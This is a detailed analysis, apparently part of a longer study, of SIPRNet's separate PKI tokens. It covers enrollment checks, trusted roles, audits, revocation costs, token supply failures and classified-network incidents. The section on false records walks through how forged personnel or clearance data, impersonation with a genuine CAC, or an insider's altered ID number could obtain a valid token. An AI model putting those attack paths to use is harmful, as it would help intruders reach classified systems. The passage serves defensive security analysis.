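Senior officials' staff present a similar problem because they need to read the official's mail. The department gives them tokens that open the official's account but carry their own identifiers, so they cannot sign as the official.

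To get a certificate for a machine, its sponsor must normally prove that they hold a valid NSS certificate of their own. Machines such as workstations, firewalls, routers and databases can then renew their certificates without the sponsor's help, but the sponsor must prove their identity again at least every six years. Some machines enroll automatically with only an identifier and a password, and the committee gives their certificates a separate policy identifier.

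Machine credentials were separated later than the rules alone would suggest. In 2011, an older PKI that operated under the Defense Department's own certificate policy and also served unclassified networks was still issuing certificates for SIPRNet machines. The Air Force's *Network Access Made Easy and Secure with the New SIPRNet Hardware Token* (2011) recommended the NSS PKI instead and predicted that the older certificates would become less common.

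Air Force service accounts, which software uses to run in the background, still use passwords because they cannot log in with smart tokens. The department prohibits people from logging in with these accounts, requires a new password at least every 60 days, and tells staff to block any outside connection that the account's approval does not cover. These restrictions address a real weakness, since the 2023 Okta intruder got in with a service account's password.

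### What enrollment takes from the ordinary identity system

SIPRNet has its own cards and issuers, but the captain's enrollment relied on sources outside the NSS PKI. Her CAC was sufficient proof of identity, Secure DEERS supplied the personnel data for her certificates, and the clearance check depended on an outside security database.

The first two inputs are related. The Defense Manpower Data Center keeps Secure DEERS, and it also keeps the ordinary enrollment database that the CAC offices use. It is the department's main source of identity data for people in the Air Force. Public documents do not explain how records get from the ordinary database to the secure one. If the secure database copies records from the ordinary one, a false entry in the ordinary database could end up in both.

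The committee excludes outside databases from what it calls the registration authority system, so its rules for protecting and auditing that system do not cover them. Other regulations may protect these databases well, but a registration officer can follow all the committee's rules and still act on a false record.

The citizenship, clearance and account checks also depend on the fourth check, identity. They cover the person named on the application, and only the identity check connects that name to the person at the desk. An ordinary CAC can satisfy the identity check.

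### What a false record could achieve

An attacker with write access to the ordinary personnel system might invent an employee and obtain a genuine CAC in that name. An accomplice could take the card to a registration office to apply for a SIPRNet token. The identity check would succeed, even if the officer asked the card's issuer to confirm it, because the card would be real. The application would still fail because the invented employee would have no clearance or SIPRNet account.

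To get further, the attacker would also need a false clearance record. If the registration officer and the security manager who signs the account request consult the same database, that record could deceive them both. The sponsor is the better safeguard, because the sponsor has to state that this person has work to do on SIPRNet. An attacker who controls a sponsor's CAC and PIN might forge the sponsor's signature, if the form accepts CAC signatures.

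Impersonating a real user would be easier. Suppose the attacker obtained a CAC with the accomplice's photograph but the name and ID number of the captain, who already has a clearance and an account. The accomplice would pass the citizenship, clearance and account checks, because they would be run on the captain. The SIPRNet login name comes from the ID number, so the new token would probably open the captain's account.

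Three obstacles would remain. Staff at the base might know the captain, her commander would have to sign for a new token, and the accomplice would have to reach a SIPRNet workstation. These obstacles are human and physical, so a separate root certificate does not strengthen them. But they would stop an attacker who worked only over the network, because someone has to appear in person. A foreign intelligence service would have to risk an agent for each token.

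A dishonest insider could benefit from a smaller change. If Secure DEERS listed another person's ID number in his record, he would still pass all four checks truthfully, but his certificate might open that person's account. The registration authority is responsible for the accuracy of the data in each certificate and has to investigate duplicate names. A wrong number beside a correct name would be harder to spot, and the insider would have no reason to report it.

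False records could also lock people out. If a database wrongly showed that the captain's clearance had ended, the committee's rules would require the issuer to revoke her certificates. Staff must verify that a revocation request is justified and authentic, but the false entry would appear to justify the request. The committee does not allow a revoked certificate to be restored, so she would have to enroll again in person after the record was corrected.

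## Who issues the credentials and how the issuers are checked

An attacker who has taken over the unclassified network still has no credential that works on SIPRNet, and would have to target the people who hold SIPRNet tokens or the people who issue them. A stolen token and PIN open only one user's account, but a registration authority (RA) officer can approve a certificate in any user's name, and servers will accept it because a genuine certificate authority signed it. If a network has 300 users and two RA officers, an attacker would do better to target the officers.

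Before the certificate authority signs a certificate, it confirms which officer sent the request and that nobody has altered it, but it relies on the officer to have verified the applicant's identity. The Committee on National Security Systems says the functions of the issuing staff "form the basis of trust in the entire NSS PKI". To protect these functions, the committee sets standards for the people who do this work and divides the work so that abuse should take more than one person.

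### The four trusted roles

A trusted role is a job in which a mistake or a malicious act could undermine the PKI. The committee defines four:

| Role | Main duties | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| CA operators | Run and maintain the certificate authority, generate and back up its keys, publish revocation lists, authorize RA officers | May not approve certificates for ordinary users |
| RA officers | Verify applicants, approve and revoke certificates, recover escrowed encryption keys | May not run the certificate authority |
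| Trusted agents | Check applicants' identity and documents for an RA officer | May not approve a certificate, a revocation or a key recovery |
| Security auditors | Review and archive logs, carry out internal audits | May not hold any other trusted role |

The registration authority officers' group also includes technicians who install and maintain the registration equipment. Whether someone holds a trusted role depends on what she can do, whatever her job title, so a help desk employee who could lift a certificate's suspension would hold one.

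Everyone in these roles, including contractors, must be a US citizen with a Secret clearance, a written appointment and no felony conviction. CA operators and auditors also need a background investigation that goes back up to ten years. RA officers do not, even though they are the ones who can approve a new credential.

### Keeping the roles apart

Someone who was both a CA operator and an RA officer could approve a false applicant and then change the system that recorded the approval. The committee therefore bars operators from being RA officers, but lets them do an RA officer's work when they issue certificates to other certificate authorities or to RA officers.

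The second exception is hard to avoid because someone has to enroll the first RA officer. A dishonest operator cannot give an invented user a certificate, but might use this exception to authorize an invented RA officer, who could then issue one. Administering the certificate authority takes two people, but the committee does not say whether authorizing an RA officer counts as administration.

Operators and registration authority (RA) officers use a credential reserved for their trusted work. An RA officer also has a dedicated account on the registration workstation and may not use it on any other machine. If the workstation has other uses, registration must be completely segregated from them, for example on a swappable hard drive, and staff must cut the power between uses to clear the memory. If an RA officer opens a malicious attachment in her everyday SIPRNet email, the intruder may get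 into her mailbox, but the key that approves certificates is on her separate credential.

### What takes two people

The committee requires at least two people in trusted roles for these tasks:

- generating, activating or backing up the certificate authority's keys
- administering or maintaining the certificate authority
- physical access to its equipment
- access to any copy of the device that holds its keys
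- archiving or deleting its logs
- recovering a user's escrowed encryption key for someone else.

A technical or mechanical barrier, such as a pair of locks, must enforce the two-person rule at the equipment. An auditor does not count as the second person, except for audit tasks. One of the two people who archive or delete logs must be an auditor, so two operators cannot erase the record of their own work.

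Issuing a certificate to an ordinary user is not on the list, so one RA officer can do it alone. When a trusted agent forwards the application, two people take part, but the RA officer may never have met the applicant and then depends on the agent's word. A dishonest RA officer still faces two checks, because other staff create the network account and an auditor may later question the approval. Neither would immediately stop an officer who approved a second token in the name of someone who already had an account.

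### The smallest staff

The committee does not publish a minimum headcount, but one follows from its rules:

1. **Two CA operators.** Maintenance and physical access each take two people. Only operators and auditors may have physical access to the equipment, which rules out RA officers, and auditors do not count toward the two.
2. **One RA officer.** An operator cannot do this job for ordinary users.
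3. **One security auditor.** Nobody in another trusted role can do this job, but one auditor may cover both the certificate authority and registration.

The total is four. An operator can pair with the RA officer to recover a key for a third party, or with the auditor to archive logs. The network needs no trusted agents if the RA officer sees every applicant herself.

A staff of four has no cover for absences. If one operator is ill, nobody can do maintenance. If the RA officer is away, new users wait for tokens. An RA officer also has to authenticate most revocation requests, though as a fallback the committee lets a certificate authority summarily revoke certificates it has issued. An auditor can take two weeks' leave between monthly reviews but cannot be away for long.

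A spare in one role cannot fill in for someone in another, so covering one absence in each role takes seven people, with three operators, two RA officers and two auditors. For similar reasons, the Department of the Air Force requires its local registration offices to have at least two registration staff at every base. Requiring two RA officers to approve each certificate, which the committee does not do, would take at least five people, or eight with cover.

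### Logs and audits

A registration system's log records every certificate request and every use of an RA officer's signing key. Operators and registration staff are not allowed to control the logging process. If logging fails, the committee requires the certificate authority or registration office to stop all work except revocation and suspension until logging resumes.

An automated system can examine every log record and send alerts in real time. Otherwise, the security auditor must review the logs by hand at least monthly and examine at least 33 percent of the data recorded since the last review. If the auditor picks a third of the entries at random, there is about a two in three chance of missing a single false approval, and later monthly reviews don't have to return to it. Even if the entry is in the sample, it may look genuine, because the log can show that an officer's key approved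 a certificate but not that the applicant appeared in person. On a small network with 300 users and three-year certificates, there are only about eight approvals a month, few enough for the auditor to compare each one with its signed identity declaration.

As a separate check, people outside the operation conduct compliance audits. A certificate authority must pass one before it starts work and have a full one at least every three years. In the years between, the agency may submit a shorter review instead if the last full audit had no significant findings and nothing has changed since. RA officers also have a full audit every three years. This drops to one year if the previous audit found discrepancies, the practice rules for their work changed, or there was staff turnover in the role, which a small office will often have.

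The compliance auditor must be either a private firm independent of the audited organization or a part of that organization separate enough to be unbiased. The auditor may not have built or maintained the system. Auditors must immediately report any critical failure that contributes to an ongoing compromise, so that officials can decide whether to shut the system down.

The Department of the Air Force also has a security officer audit registration workstations and archive their logs. Local registration staff assess themselves against a checklist every year and send the results to the central registration authority. This can catch a forgotten procedure, but it is little use against dishonest staff because they fill in the checklist themselves.

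### When an issuer's key is compromised

Suppose investigators discover that an intruder could have used an RA officer's key. The committee sets out what happens next:

1. The certificate authority revokes the officer's own certificate and publishes the revocation immediately.
2. Investigators work out the earliest date on which the key might have been compromised.
3. The certificate authority revokes every certificate the officer has approved since that date.
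4. A security auditor searches the records of the key escrow store for encryption keys that the intruder might have obtained, and the certificate authority revokes the matching certificates as well.

Step 3 cancels the credentials of many honest users. The certificates the officer approved carry the same signature as those the intruder approved with her key, so nobody can tell them apart by looking at them. If the intruder used a false certificate to request another, that one must also be revoked, even if a different officer handled it.

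If a trusted agent's key may have been compromised, the procedure covers every certificate the agent was involved with since the suspected date of compromise, even though an RA officer gave final approval for each one. RA officers who received key recovery requests from the agent must also review their records.

An officer who leaves on ordinary terms loses only her own certificate. If she is dismissed for negligence, the certificate authority must revoke every certificate she approved, except those it knows she approved before the negligence began. If missing records leave the timing unclear, it must revoke those certificates too.

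### An example with 300 users

The cost of a compromised key depends mainly on how far back the suspected date lies. Take a protected network with 300 users and two RA officers, and assume the following:

- Each user has one token with three certificates, all valid for three years.
- An RA officer approves renewals as well as first issues.
- Approvals are spread evenly over time and between the two officers.
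- No users join or leave, and nobody loses a token.
- A replacement visit takes half an hour of an officer's time.

The network then needs 300 ÷ 3 = 100 approvals a year, or 50 for each officer. If one officer's key has been exposed for *t* years, 50 × *t* users lose their certificates. The number stops growing at three years, because older certificates have already expired.

| Key exposed for | Users who must enroll again | Certificates revoked | Officer time |
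|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | about 4 | about 12 | 2 hours |
| 6 months | 25 | 75 | 12.5 hours |
| 1 year | 50 | 150 | 25 hours |
| 3 years, or unknown | 150 | 450 | 75 hours |

Replacing credentials for the users in the first row would hardly disrupt the office. In the last row, half the network loses its logins, and a single remaining officer would need almost two 40-hour weeks to see everyone. If the officer whose key was stolen is innocent, an operator or her colleague can check her identity, and she can help with the queue once she has a new certificate. The half-hour visit is a guess, but doubling it would only double the figures in the last column.

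The network cannot stagger the revocations to shorten the queue, because the committee allows no grace period. The committee also requires full in-person registration after a revocation for compromise, which presumably covers these users. Managers would therefore have a motive to choose a late date for the start of the exposure. Detailed logs make the date harder to misstate, and they can also reduce the number of visits. If evidence moves the date from three years ago to six months ago, the number falls from 150 to 25.

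With one RA officer, all 300 users would lose their certificates if the date of the officer's compromise were unknown. With three officers, 100 users would lose theirs, but an attacker would have three officers to choose from. If an intruder obtained the certificate authority's signing key, all 300 users would need new certificates regardless of who had approved them, which helps explain why the committee requires two people for that key and only one for an ordinary approval.

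### Can a small team keep these roles apart?

Seven people in three separate roles is a lot for a company with a ten-person security team. Small teams also depend on administrators who can fix anything, which separation of duties doesn't allow. Under pressure, colleagues may share passwords or sign for each other, so that the roles are no longer separate in practice.

Most of these duties are part-time, so they take less staff time than the headcount suggests. In the example, routine approvals take about 50 hours of officer time a year. The committee allows trusted staff to do other work as long as it doesn't interfere or conflict with the role. Operators could come from an infrastructure team, RA officers from the staff who handle new employees, and auditors from finance or internal audit.

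An organization can also share a certificate authority, as many agencies do on SIPRNet. The provider then supplies the operators, and the organization needs only a registration authority officer and an auditor, or two of each to cover absences. But the organization has to trust the provider's staff, and a provider with many customers is an attractive target. Okta, which manages logins for many companies, was breached in 2023.

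Similar rules exist outside classified networks. Part 37 of Title 6 of the federal regulations (reproduced on the website CustomsMobile) covers state driver's licenses. An appendix calls for a documented procedure for appointing people to trusted roles and for "separation of duties" suited to the security concerns of each function. The practice therefore does not depend on secrecy law. The example is less useful as a guide for small teams, since state licensing agencies can draw on many employees.

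An organization that runs its own certificate authority still needs at least four people, so a startup with three technical staff cannot meet the committee's rules. A company with hundreds of employees can, but it will have more trouble keeping its auditors independent. The committee bars auditors from the other trusted roles but does not require them to report to a different manager, so in a small company the person who reviews the logs may work for the person who runs the system.

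## What the separate system costs in staff, equipment and lost access

A network with 300 users can issue its own credentials with four people, most of them part-time. SIPRNet has about 500,000 users, some in war zones, and the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has reported on its tokens in almost every fiscal year since 2011. Most of the problems in these reports came from supplying, counting and replacing the tokens, and few came from the cryptography.

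### No supply system for a second card

DOT&E grades a system effective if users can do their work with it, and suitable if the organization can keep it supplied, working and supported. The unclassified PKI behind the CAC got both grades after tests in early 2008, according to DOT&E's *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI)*. In 2011 DOT&E graded the SIPRNet tokens effective but not suitable. It judged the technology sound, but found the procedures, training and supply arrangements immature.

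Gould, Aronin and Bronson (2015) studied the program after it missed its legal deadline. They worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. In *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Increment 2 Root Cause Analysis (RCA)*, they explained that the CAC already had a supply system when its PKI was upgraded, because the Defense Manpower Data Center ordered, shipped and tracked the cards, while SIPRNet had nothing equivalent. The program office told the reviewers that it had not used the CAC project as a guide because it thought the comparison did not apply. The reviewers disagreed, and concluded that nobody in charge had understood how much work it would take to track and manage the tokens.

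Each military service devised its own method of tracking tokens, often a spreadsheet filled in by hand, and the results were hard to reconcile. The reviewers estimated that the department went two and a half years without a common process. The inventory system that the Defense Manpower Data Center delivered in 2012 tracked shipments to issuing sites but not tokens issued to individual users. It ran on a different network from the Token Management System, so staff had to keep the two consistent by hand. DOT&E found in 2013 that the new system added steps without much benefit, and the services kept using their spreadsheets.

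The department's chief information officer had ordered that all SIPRNet users, about 500,000 people, have tokens by the end of 2012. In mid-October, DOT&E counted more than 530,000 tokens distributed to the services and agencies but only 78,300 in use. The bottleneck was registration staff at more than 100 sites, who would have had to issue about 38,000 tokens a week for the remaining eleven weeks to meet the order. DOT&E later reported that the department had met the order for its "initial target population", but did not publish the size of that population. Some contractors, intelligence staff and tactical units still had no tokens.

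Machines that prepare many tokens at once helped, and the services went from having 15 of them in late 2012 to more than 45 a year later. Letting trusted agents reset PINs in the field also helped.

### Cards that broke

About 10 percent of the tokens issued in a June 2010 trial were defective. The NSA then limited production to 25,001 tokens and asked for an accelerated life test, in which an independent laboratory tries to reproduce three years of use. The test covered temperature, humidity, salt, fog and static electricity. The tokens passed, apart from some risk of damage from static, according to DOT&E. In January 2011 the NSA released the 25,001 tokens and approved the purchase of 60,000 more.

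The operational test that followed looked reassuring. The program office issued 17,194 tokens over seven months, and users reported 58 failures. The requirement was for 91 percent of tokens to last at least three years. If the office issued the tokens at an even pace, the average token had been in use for three and a half months, and at the same failure rate about 3.5 percent would fail within three years.

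That projection assumes that an old token is no more likely to fail than a new one. Gould and colleagues reported a later suspicion that the stress of repeated insertion into the reader was a leading cause of failure. The life test had concentrated on heat, moisture and rough handling. A seven-month trial with mostly new cards would also have missed such slow wear. Neither test covered tokens that staff had wiped and reissued.

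The published failure figures vary widely, partly because they measure different things:

| When | Finding | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June 2010 | About 10% of tokens defective | An early version, before the life test |
| 2011 | 58 failures among 17,194 tokens | Most tokens only a few months old |
| 2013 | Users reported failure rates of up to 15% | The program did not track failures accurately |
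| February 2014 | Reports of 30% in the US Southern Command and up to 50% in Jordan | No counts published |
| 2017 | Average life of 26,605 hours for one make and 1,175 for another | A sample of 365 users |

The 2017 test is the most useful because it measured hours of use. The longer-lived of the two tokens came from Giesecke and Devrient, a second supplier that the program had brought in because of the earlier failures. The other was version 4.0c from SafeNet, the original supplier. Both missed the target of 43,000 hours. That target is far longer than anyone would use one token because it is an average, which must be well above three years' use for most tokens to last three years.

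If tokens fail at a constant rate, the share that survive *h* hours of use is e^(−*h*/*M*), where *M* is the average life. Over three years with 250 working days each, a token used for eight hours a day reaches 6,000 hours, while one used for an hour a day reaches 750.

| Average life | Tokens that last three years at 1 hour a day | Tokens that last three years at 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 43,000 hours (target) | 98% | 87% |
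| 26,605 hours (Giesecke and Devrient) | 97% | 80% |
| 1,175 hours (SafeNet 4.0c) | 53% | under 1% |

DOT&E found that most people in the sample used their tokens for less than an hour a day, while a small group used them for much longer. Poor tokens therefore caused the most trouble for the heaviest users, who probably also had the most urgent work on the network. DOT&E questioned whether a single requirement suited both groups. In 2014 the department's chief information officer had already told the program to raise the requirement because the existing 6,000 hours was too low for many users, but DOT&E reported that the program had not done so a year later.

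### Replacing the cards in a hurry

In 2014, DOT&E reported that the Marine Corps and the Air Force were to receive 65,000 replacement tokens before the NSA had certified their corrected operating system as secure. In 2016 the program began issuing the redesigned SafeNet token and the second supplier's card, but most sites still lacked the software to use them.

The program office had bought 566,500 of the second supplier's tokens by 2017. The services then discovered that the tokens did not work with many thin and zero clients, which are desktop terminals that do little or no computing and display a session running on a server. The program office had known about the fault since December 2016 but had not started looking for its cause. DOT&E found that the office's test laboratory did not resemble the systems people used in the field.

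DOT&E reported in 2018 that the NSA had not fully documented or followed its formal security assessment for these tokens, and recommended full certification tests. The NSA set up a token evaluation process and a working group in fiscal 2020, but DOT&E found that year that it still had not fully followed the formal certification process before deploying new tokens. The separate card thus required additional security testing, which officials neglected when users needed replacements quickly.

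### Counting the tokens

The department reissues SIPRNet tokens, unlike CACs, which saves a card each time but requires the organization to track each token through return, storage and reissue. In January 2013 testers tried a function for blocking lost or damaged tokens. It correctly blocked all 23 tokens on the list, but it also stopped local staff from preparing valid returned tokens for reissue, so a central officer had to step in each time.

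By early 2021, more than 143,000 tokens were unaccounted for. DOT&E valued them at over $1.4 million and rated the Token Management System unsuitable partly for this reason. At about $10 a token, replacing the cards of all 500,000 users would cost about $5 million, excluding staff time. Reusing tokens saved little compared with the work of tracking them.

The security risk is unclear because DOT&E did not publish how many of the 143,000 tokens, if any, held live certificates. The program office improved its order tracking in fiscal 2023. Tests the next year, about thirteen years after the first test found the gap, showed "significant improvement" in token accounting, according to DOT&E.

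During the 2021 test, DOT&E also found that the program office had interfered with the collection of test data. It concluded that the interference had not affected its findings, but raised the matter with the NSA's leadership. Testers found that servers could not always check the list of revoked certificates within the required time, which could let someone with a cancelled token into a restricted system.

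### Working without a token

A broken token keeps its owner off SIPRNet until someone issues another. In a February 2014 assessment that Gould and colleagues quote, Pentagon officials reported that "numerous locations" in Afghanistan had lost SIPRNet access because of unreliable tokens. People at outlying camps had to travel to another site for a replacement. DOT&E reported in a December 2015 memorandum that unreliable tokens were still impeding missions that needed SIPRNet.

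Replacements were also scarce, and the services had to ration tokens in fiscal 2016. DOT&E blamed poor supply planning, high failure rates and long waits for the new types. In 2017, some users with new tokens had intermittent trouble logging on, or signing and encrypting email.

Between the 2011 and 2013 tests, the core PKI had unplanned outages of four and six hours, and users reported twelve days of poor performance. While the issuing system is down, people with working tokens can usually still log in if servers have a current revocation list, but new users and people with broken tokens have to wait.

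In 2011 DOT&E warned that users would have to keep using several passwords if tokens were slow to reach them. An organization that cannot replace cards quickly will be tempted to keep an easier login as a backup, which an attacker can also use.

DOT&E has not published an estimate of the working time users lost, but its other figures allow a rough guess at the scale. If 15 percent of 500,000 tokens failed within three years, registration staff would issue 75,000 replacements. At half an hour each, as in the earlier example of a 300-user network, that would take 12,500 hours of staff time a year, not counting users' travel and waiting. The 15 percent is the top of a range of user reports with no stated time period, so the true figure could be much lower.

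### What the department paid

The program began in 2009, and its full deployment decision, the formal approval to finish the rollout, was scheduled for March 2013. In late 2013 the NSA declared a "critical change", the legal category for a program that has badly overrun its schedule or budget. The deployment decision later slipped to 2018 and then to September 2024.

According to the Department of Defense's *2016 Major Automated Information System Annual Report* (2016), the estimated cost in 2015 dollars was:

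- $242.2 million for development and purchases
- $257.3 million for operation and support
- $499.5 million in total.

The department capped operating costs at an average of $29.6 million a year from 2019 to 2028. For 500,000 users, the cap comes to about $59 per person a year, roughly six times the price of a token. An earlier estimate had left out ten years of operating costs, which is one reason the program later exceeded its cost limit.

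Besides SIPRNet tokens, these totals include certificates for machines on both networks and an alternative token for administrators on the unclassified one. The services supply the local registration staff, and it is unclear how much of their pay the estimate includes. It presumably leaves out the second computers, monitors and network connections that people need if they work on both networks. HigherGov's *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Modernization*, a later listing on a website that tracks federal contracts, gives an idea of the cost of renewing the central systems. According to the listing, DISA expected to spend between $10 million and $50 million, not all of it for SIPRNet, on moving its PKI from government data centers to a mix of commercial facilities and cloud services.

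The department considered dropping the second card. In late 2014 or early 2015 the Pentagon's acquisition chief, on the advice of the NSA's director, had the program study whether one token, one infrastructure, or both could serve the classified and unclassified networks. The study delayed the program by six months. According to DOT&E, it found in April 2015 that a merger would cost more, take longer to develop and not improve cybersecurity.

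This is the best official evidence that separation is worth its cost, but it applies to a department that had already built most of a second system. By 2015 most users had SIPRNet tokens, and a merger would have meant replacing both the tokens and the CAC. An organization starting from nothing faces a different comparison. The finding that a merger "would not improve" security also doesn't show that a merger would weaken it.

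### Why the Air Force is closing registration offices

Until 2026 the Air Force had nearly 200 local registration offices. Audits by the department's Cyber Defense Command had repeatedly produced what the Air Force calls "a high volume of critical findings". The Air Force attributes these to performance gaps and IT practices that broke the rules, which it says created cybersecurity risks and openings for insiders. It has not published the findings.

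The number of offices probably explains part of the problem. At two staff per office, the Air Force had to keep nearly 400 people trained, and those at small bases had few approvals to practice on. Because the offices assessed themselves each year, a site could repeat the same mistake until an outside inspector arrived.

Under its restructuring plan, the Air Force would keep about 30 offices, at major commands, the Air National Guard, the Air Force Reserve and a few other places. Most other bases would rely on trusted agents, who train in one to two hours and need no dedicated workstation. Agents can do about 90 percent of a local office's work, but they cannot start a request for a SIPRNet certificate, so the central registration office takes over that step. That office has a team in San Antonio and was to add a second team at Gunter Annex, Alabama, by March 1, 2026. The handover to trusted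 agents was to begin on March 15 and take several months.

The plan also changes the audits. SIPRNet registration must now pass an audit every year, and unclassified registration every three years, or more often at a site that fails. The Cyber Defense Command wants the services to do most of this work themselves. It set them a target of auditing at least 60 percent of their sites in fiscal 2026 and all within two years. It allows two auditors for 30 sites, and the Air Force planned to have two trained by mid-April 2026. At that ratio, the old network of nearly 200 offices would have needed about 13. An office that fails can be closed, and the authorities may cancel the certificates it helped to issue.

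As of early October 2026, the Air Force does not appear to have published any results, so it is unknown whether the Gunter team opened on time, how many bases have switched, or whether the number of critical findings has fallen.

The plan would move work to trusted agents, who are exempt from the command's audits, so audit results could improve partly because auditors would inspect less of the work. These agents would also do the identity check, on which the other checks depend, after an hour or two of training. In return, fewer people would have the power to request SIPRNet certificates, and they could be better trained and watched. But each of them would handle more certificates, so a compromised key would force more revocations.

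The Gunter team was to work from 7 a.m. to 4 p.m. US Central time, which is 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. in Japan. The remaining local offices may cover some overseas bases, but others would have to wait until the Gunter team was on duty.

### Tests after the rollout

DOT&E's most recent recommendations concern security more than supply. Its testers had rated the Token Management System able to withstand cyberattacks by a moderately capable adversary, but not the system that issues certificates to machines. By fiscal 2024 the program office had fixed all but one of the machine system's faults, but it did not retest that system before the full deployment decision. DOT&E recommended regular independent cyber tests after full deployment, especially as the NSA, DISA and the Defense Manpower Data Center move the PKI to cloud services. It also recommended closer monitoring of the companies that make the tokens.

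In 2016, a team that imitates long-term attackers on the Defense Department's networks found a significant vulnerability in the PKI, according to DOT&E, which classified the details. A separate credential system has its own software, suppliers and hosting sites, and attackers can look for faults in all of them, so testing continues for as long as the system runs.

### Costs of scale and costs of separation

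Much of this burden came from size. The staff of a network in one building can keep spare tokens in a locked cabinet and record them in one list. They do not have to reconcile the spreadsheets of several military services, send cards to Jordan, or audit 200 offices. They can also try a new card on every type of computer on the network before buying more, whereas the program office bought more than half a million tokens for equipment it had not fully tested.

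Some of the expense and work came from choices that a smaller organization could make differently. Reusing cards saves about $10 each, but destroying returned cards avoids most of the work of tracking them. The department issued most of its tokens within a short period, which caused the wave of renewals in 2016. A smaller organization could spread out the expiry dates by giving some of its first certificates shorter lives. The token's design also needed its own tests, repairs and certification, whereas a product already in wide use would have had a longer record of failures to examine.

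Any separate system has other costs. Staff must enroll users a second time, replace broken credentials and remove people who leave. They must also keep the central servers running and patched, and test cards and software together after each update. Small networks spread these costs over fewer users. The department could divide the cost of its central systems among 500,000 people, while a network with 300 users still needs certificate authority operators and an auditor.

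The need to replace tokens quickly is the easiest requirement to underestimate. A user who forgets an ordinary password can often reset it in minutes, but a user whose token fails needs a spare and an authorized person to issue it. If no such person is on duty at night, the user loses a shift's work or someone finds a way around the rules. A small network avoids most of the delay by keeping spares on site and a second registration officer on call. This is one reason to prefer the seven-person staff, which includes cover, over the minimum of four.

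## What separate credentials stopped and what they did not

The Defense Department has been paying for a second set of cards, readers and issuing staff since 2009. Premise 3 of the argument from precedent is that separate credentials help protect classified networks. The best evidence would be a count of the attacks that failed because SIPRNet did not accept an ordinary login, but the government does not publish one. The public record consists of a small number of incidents, most of them security failures. For each, one can ask which login the intruder or leaker used, whether it was valid on the classified network, and what separation could have changed.

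### Two intrusions into unclassified systems

In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. The tampered program affected about 18,000 public and private customers. Dark Reading's *FBI, CISA, NSA & ODNI Cite Russia in Joint Statement* reports that official investigators found the intruders went on to attack fewer than ten US government agencies, and thought the intruders were most likely Russian.

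The Justice Department was one of the victims. Its technology staff learned on December 24, 2020, that an intruder had got into its Microsoft email system. The department estimated that the intruder might have opened around 3 percent of its mailboxes and reported "no indication that any classified systems were impacted". It said this while its technical analysis was still going on, and having no indication of impact is weaker than finding that the classified systems were clean.

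Other officials did not assume that the classified side was safe. On January 5, 2021, four agencies said in a joint statement that the NSA was advising the owners of national security systems, a category that includes SIPRNet and JWICS (CISA, 2021). They did not report an intrusion on those systems.

If some of the people whose mailboxes the intruder opened also worked on SIPRNet, he could have learned what they were working on and sent convincing messages in their names. But he could not have used their email accounts to log in to SIPRNet, which fits the premise.

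In March 2011, intruders took 24,000 files from a defense contractor about weapons systems under development. The Washington Times (2011) reported that William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, thought a foreign intelligence service was responsible but declined to name the contractor or give further details. Without those details, it is unclear whether the intruders used stolen logins, so there is less to learn from this case.

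The contractor's case does show that separate credentials protect only what people keep behind them. *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010) had already disclosed that adversaries had taken thousands of files from the networks of the United States, its allies and its industry partners, including weapons blueprints and operational plans. A spy who can get weapons data from a contractor has less need to break into SIPRNet. Similarly, a company that moved its model weights to an enclave but left the model's architecture on its ordinary network would protect only part of what a thief needs.

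### Separate credentials or a separate network?

An outsider who controls a Justice Department mailbox has neither a login that works on SIPRNet nor a connection to it. Lacking either one would normally stop him, so the apparent good outcome in 2020 does not show which one mattered.

If SIPRNet accepted the CAC but stayed on its own network, a foreign intruder with a stolen CAC and its PIN would still have to reach a SIPRNet workstation. Every SIPRNet connection is physically protected and cryptographically isolated, according to *Joint Statement for the Record* (Takai and Ferguson, 2011), the testimony of two senior Defense Department officials to a Senate committee.

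If SIPRNet kept its own tokens but ran on the open internet, anyone could probe its servers for software faults, and some faults let an attacker in without a login. The separate network therefore probably does more than the separate credentials to keep outsiders out.

Separate credentials matter most where the network has openings, such as SIPRNet's edge devices and its gateways to allies and other agencies. If an administrator configured one of these badly, an intruder on the unclassified side might reach a SIPRNet server. The server could still stop him by refusing his ordinary certificate, though no published incident has tested this.

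The closest evidence is a 2023 breach at Cloudflare, where an attacker used credentials leaked through Okta to reach an internal server that accepted them. An enclave for model weights would probably have more openings than SIPRNet because it has to serve researchers and customers, so separate credentials could help a company more than they visibly help the government.

### Five failures

Five incidents on classified networks are documented well enough to show, at least roughly, how the separation failed to help:

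| Incident | Login used | Valid on that network? |
|---|---|---|
| Malware on SIPRNet and JWICS, 2008 | None of its own; it ran on computers that staff were using | Yes, the staff's own logins were valid |
| Chelsea Manning, Army intelligence analyst, 2010 | Her own SIPRNet account | Yes |
| Edward Snowden, NSA contractor, 2013 | A colleague's certificate, besides his own access | Yes, but it was not his to use |
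| Theft of CIA hacking tools, 2016 | Not identified in the CIA's published findings | Probably, since the thief was an employee |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard computer specialist, 2022–2023 | His own JWICS account | Yes |

None of these accounts describes anyone getting in with a login from an unclassified network.

#### The thumb drive malware

In October 2008, NSA analysts noticed a program inside SIPRNet that was trying to send signals to its creator. It had also infected JWICS. The program copied itself from computers to thumb drives and back. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, Washington Post, 2011) reports that officials thought someone had probably used a drive at an internet café and then plugged it into a classified computer. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the first infected one.

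The malware did not need to log in because it started on machines that staff were already using. SIPRNet did not use tokens yet, but they would have made little difference, since a user with a token can still plug in an infected drive.

Having two networks helped cause the infection. People who work on both need to move data between them, and thumb drives were convenient for this. When the Pentagon banned the drives in November 2008, officers in the field objected because they used them to download combat imagery and share reports. At a Council on Foreign Relations *Foreign Affairs Live* event, Lynn said that until the infection, officials had not thought anyone could penetrate the classified networks.

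The separate network did make it harder to get data out. To steal documents, the malware had to contact an outside computer for instructions, but SIPRNet and JWICS had very few connections to the public internet (Shachtman 2010, *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*). Officials told Nakashima that they had found no evidence that the malware reached its controller or delivered secrets to an enemy. But an officer who worked on the cleanup told Shachtman that it was unclear how much information the malware had collected and whether any had got out.

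Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence service for the infection, but some of the troops who had fought it doubted this. The program was a variant of a common worm that the security firm Symantec had rated a very low risk. If the troops were right, the classified networks were vulnerable even to malware that nobody had aimed at them.

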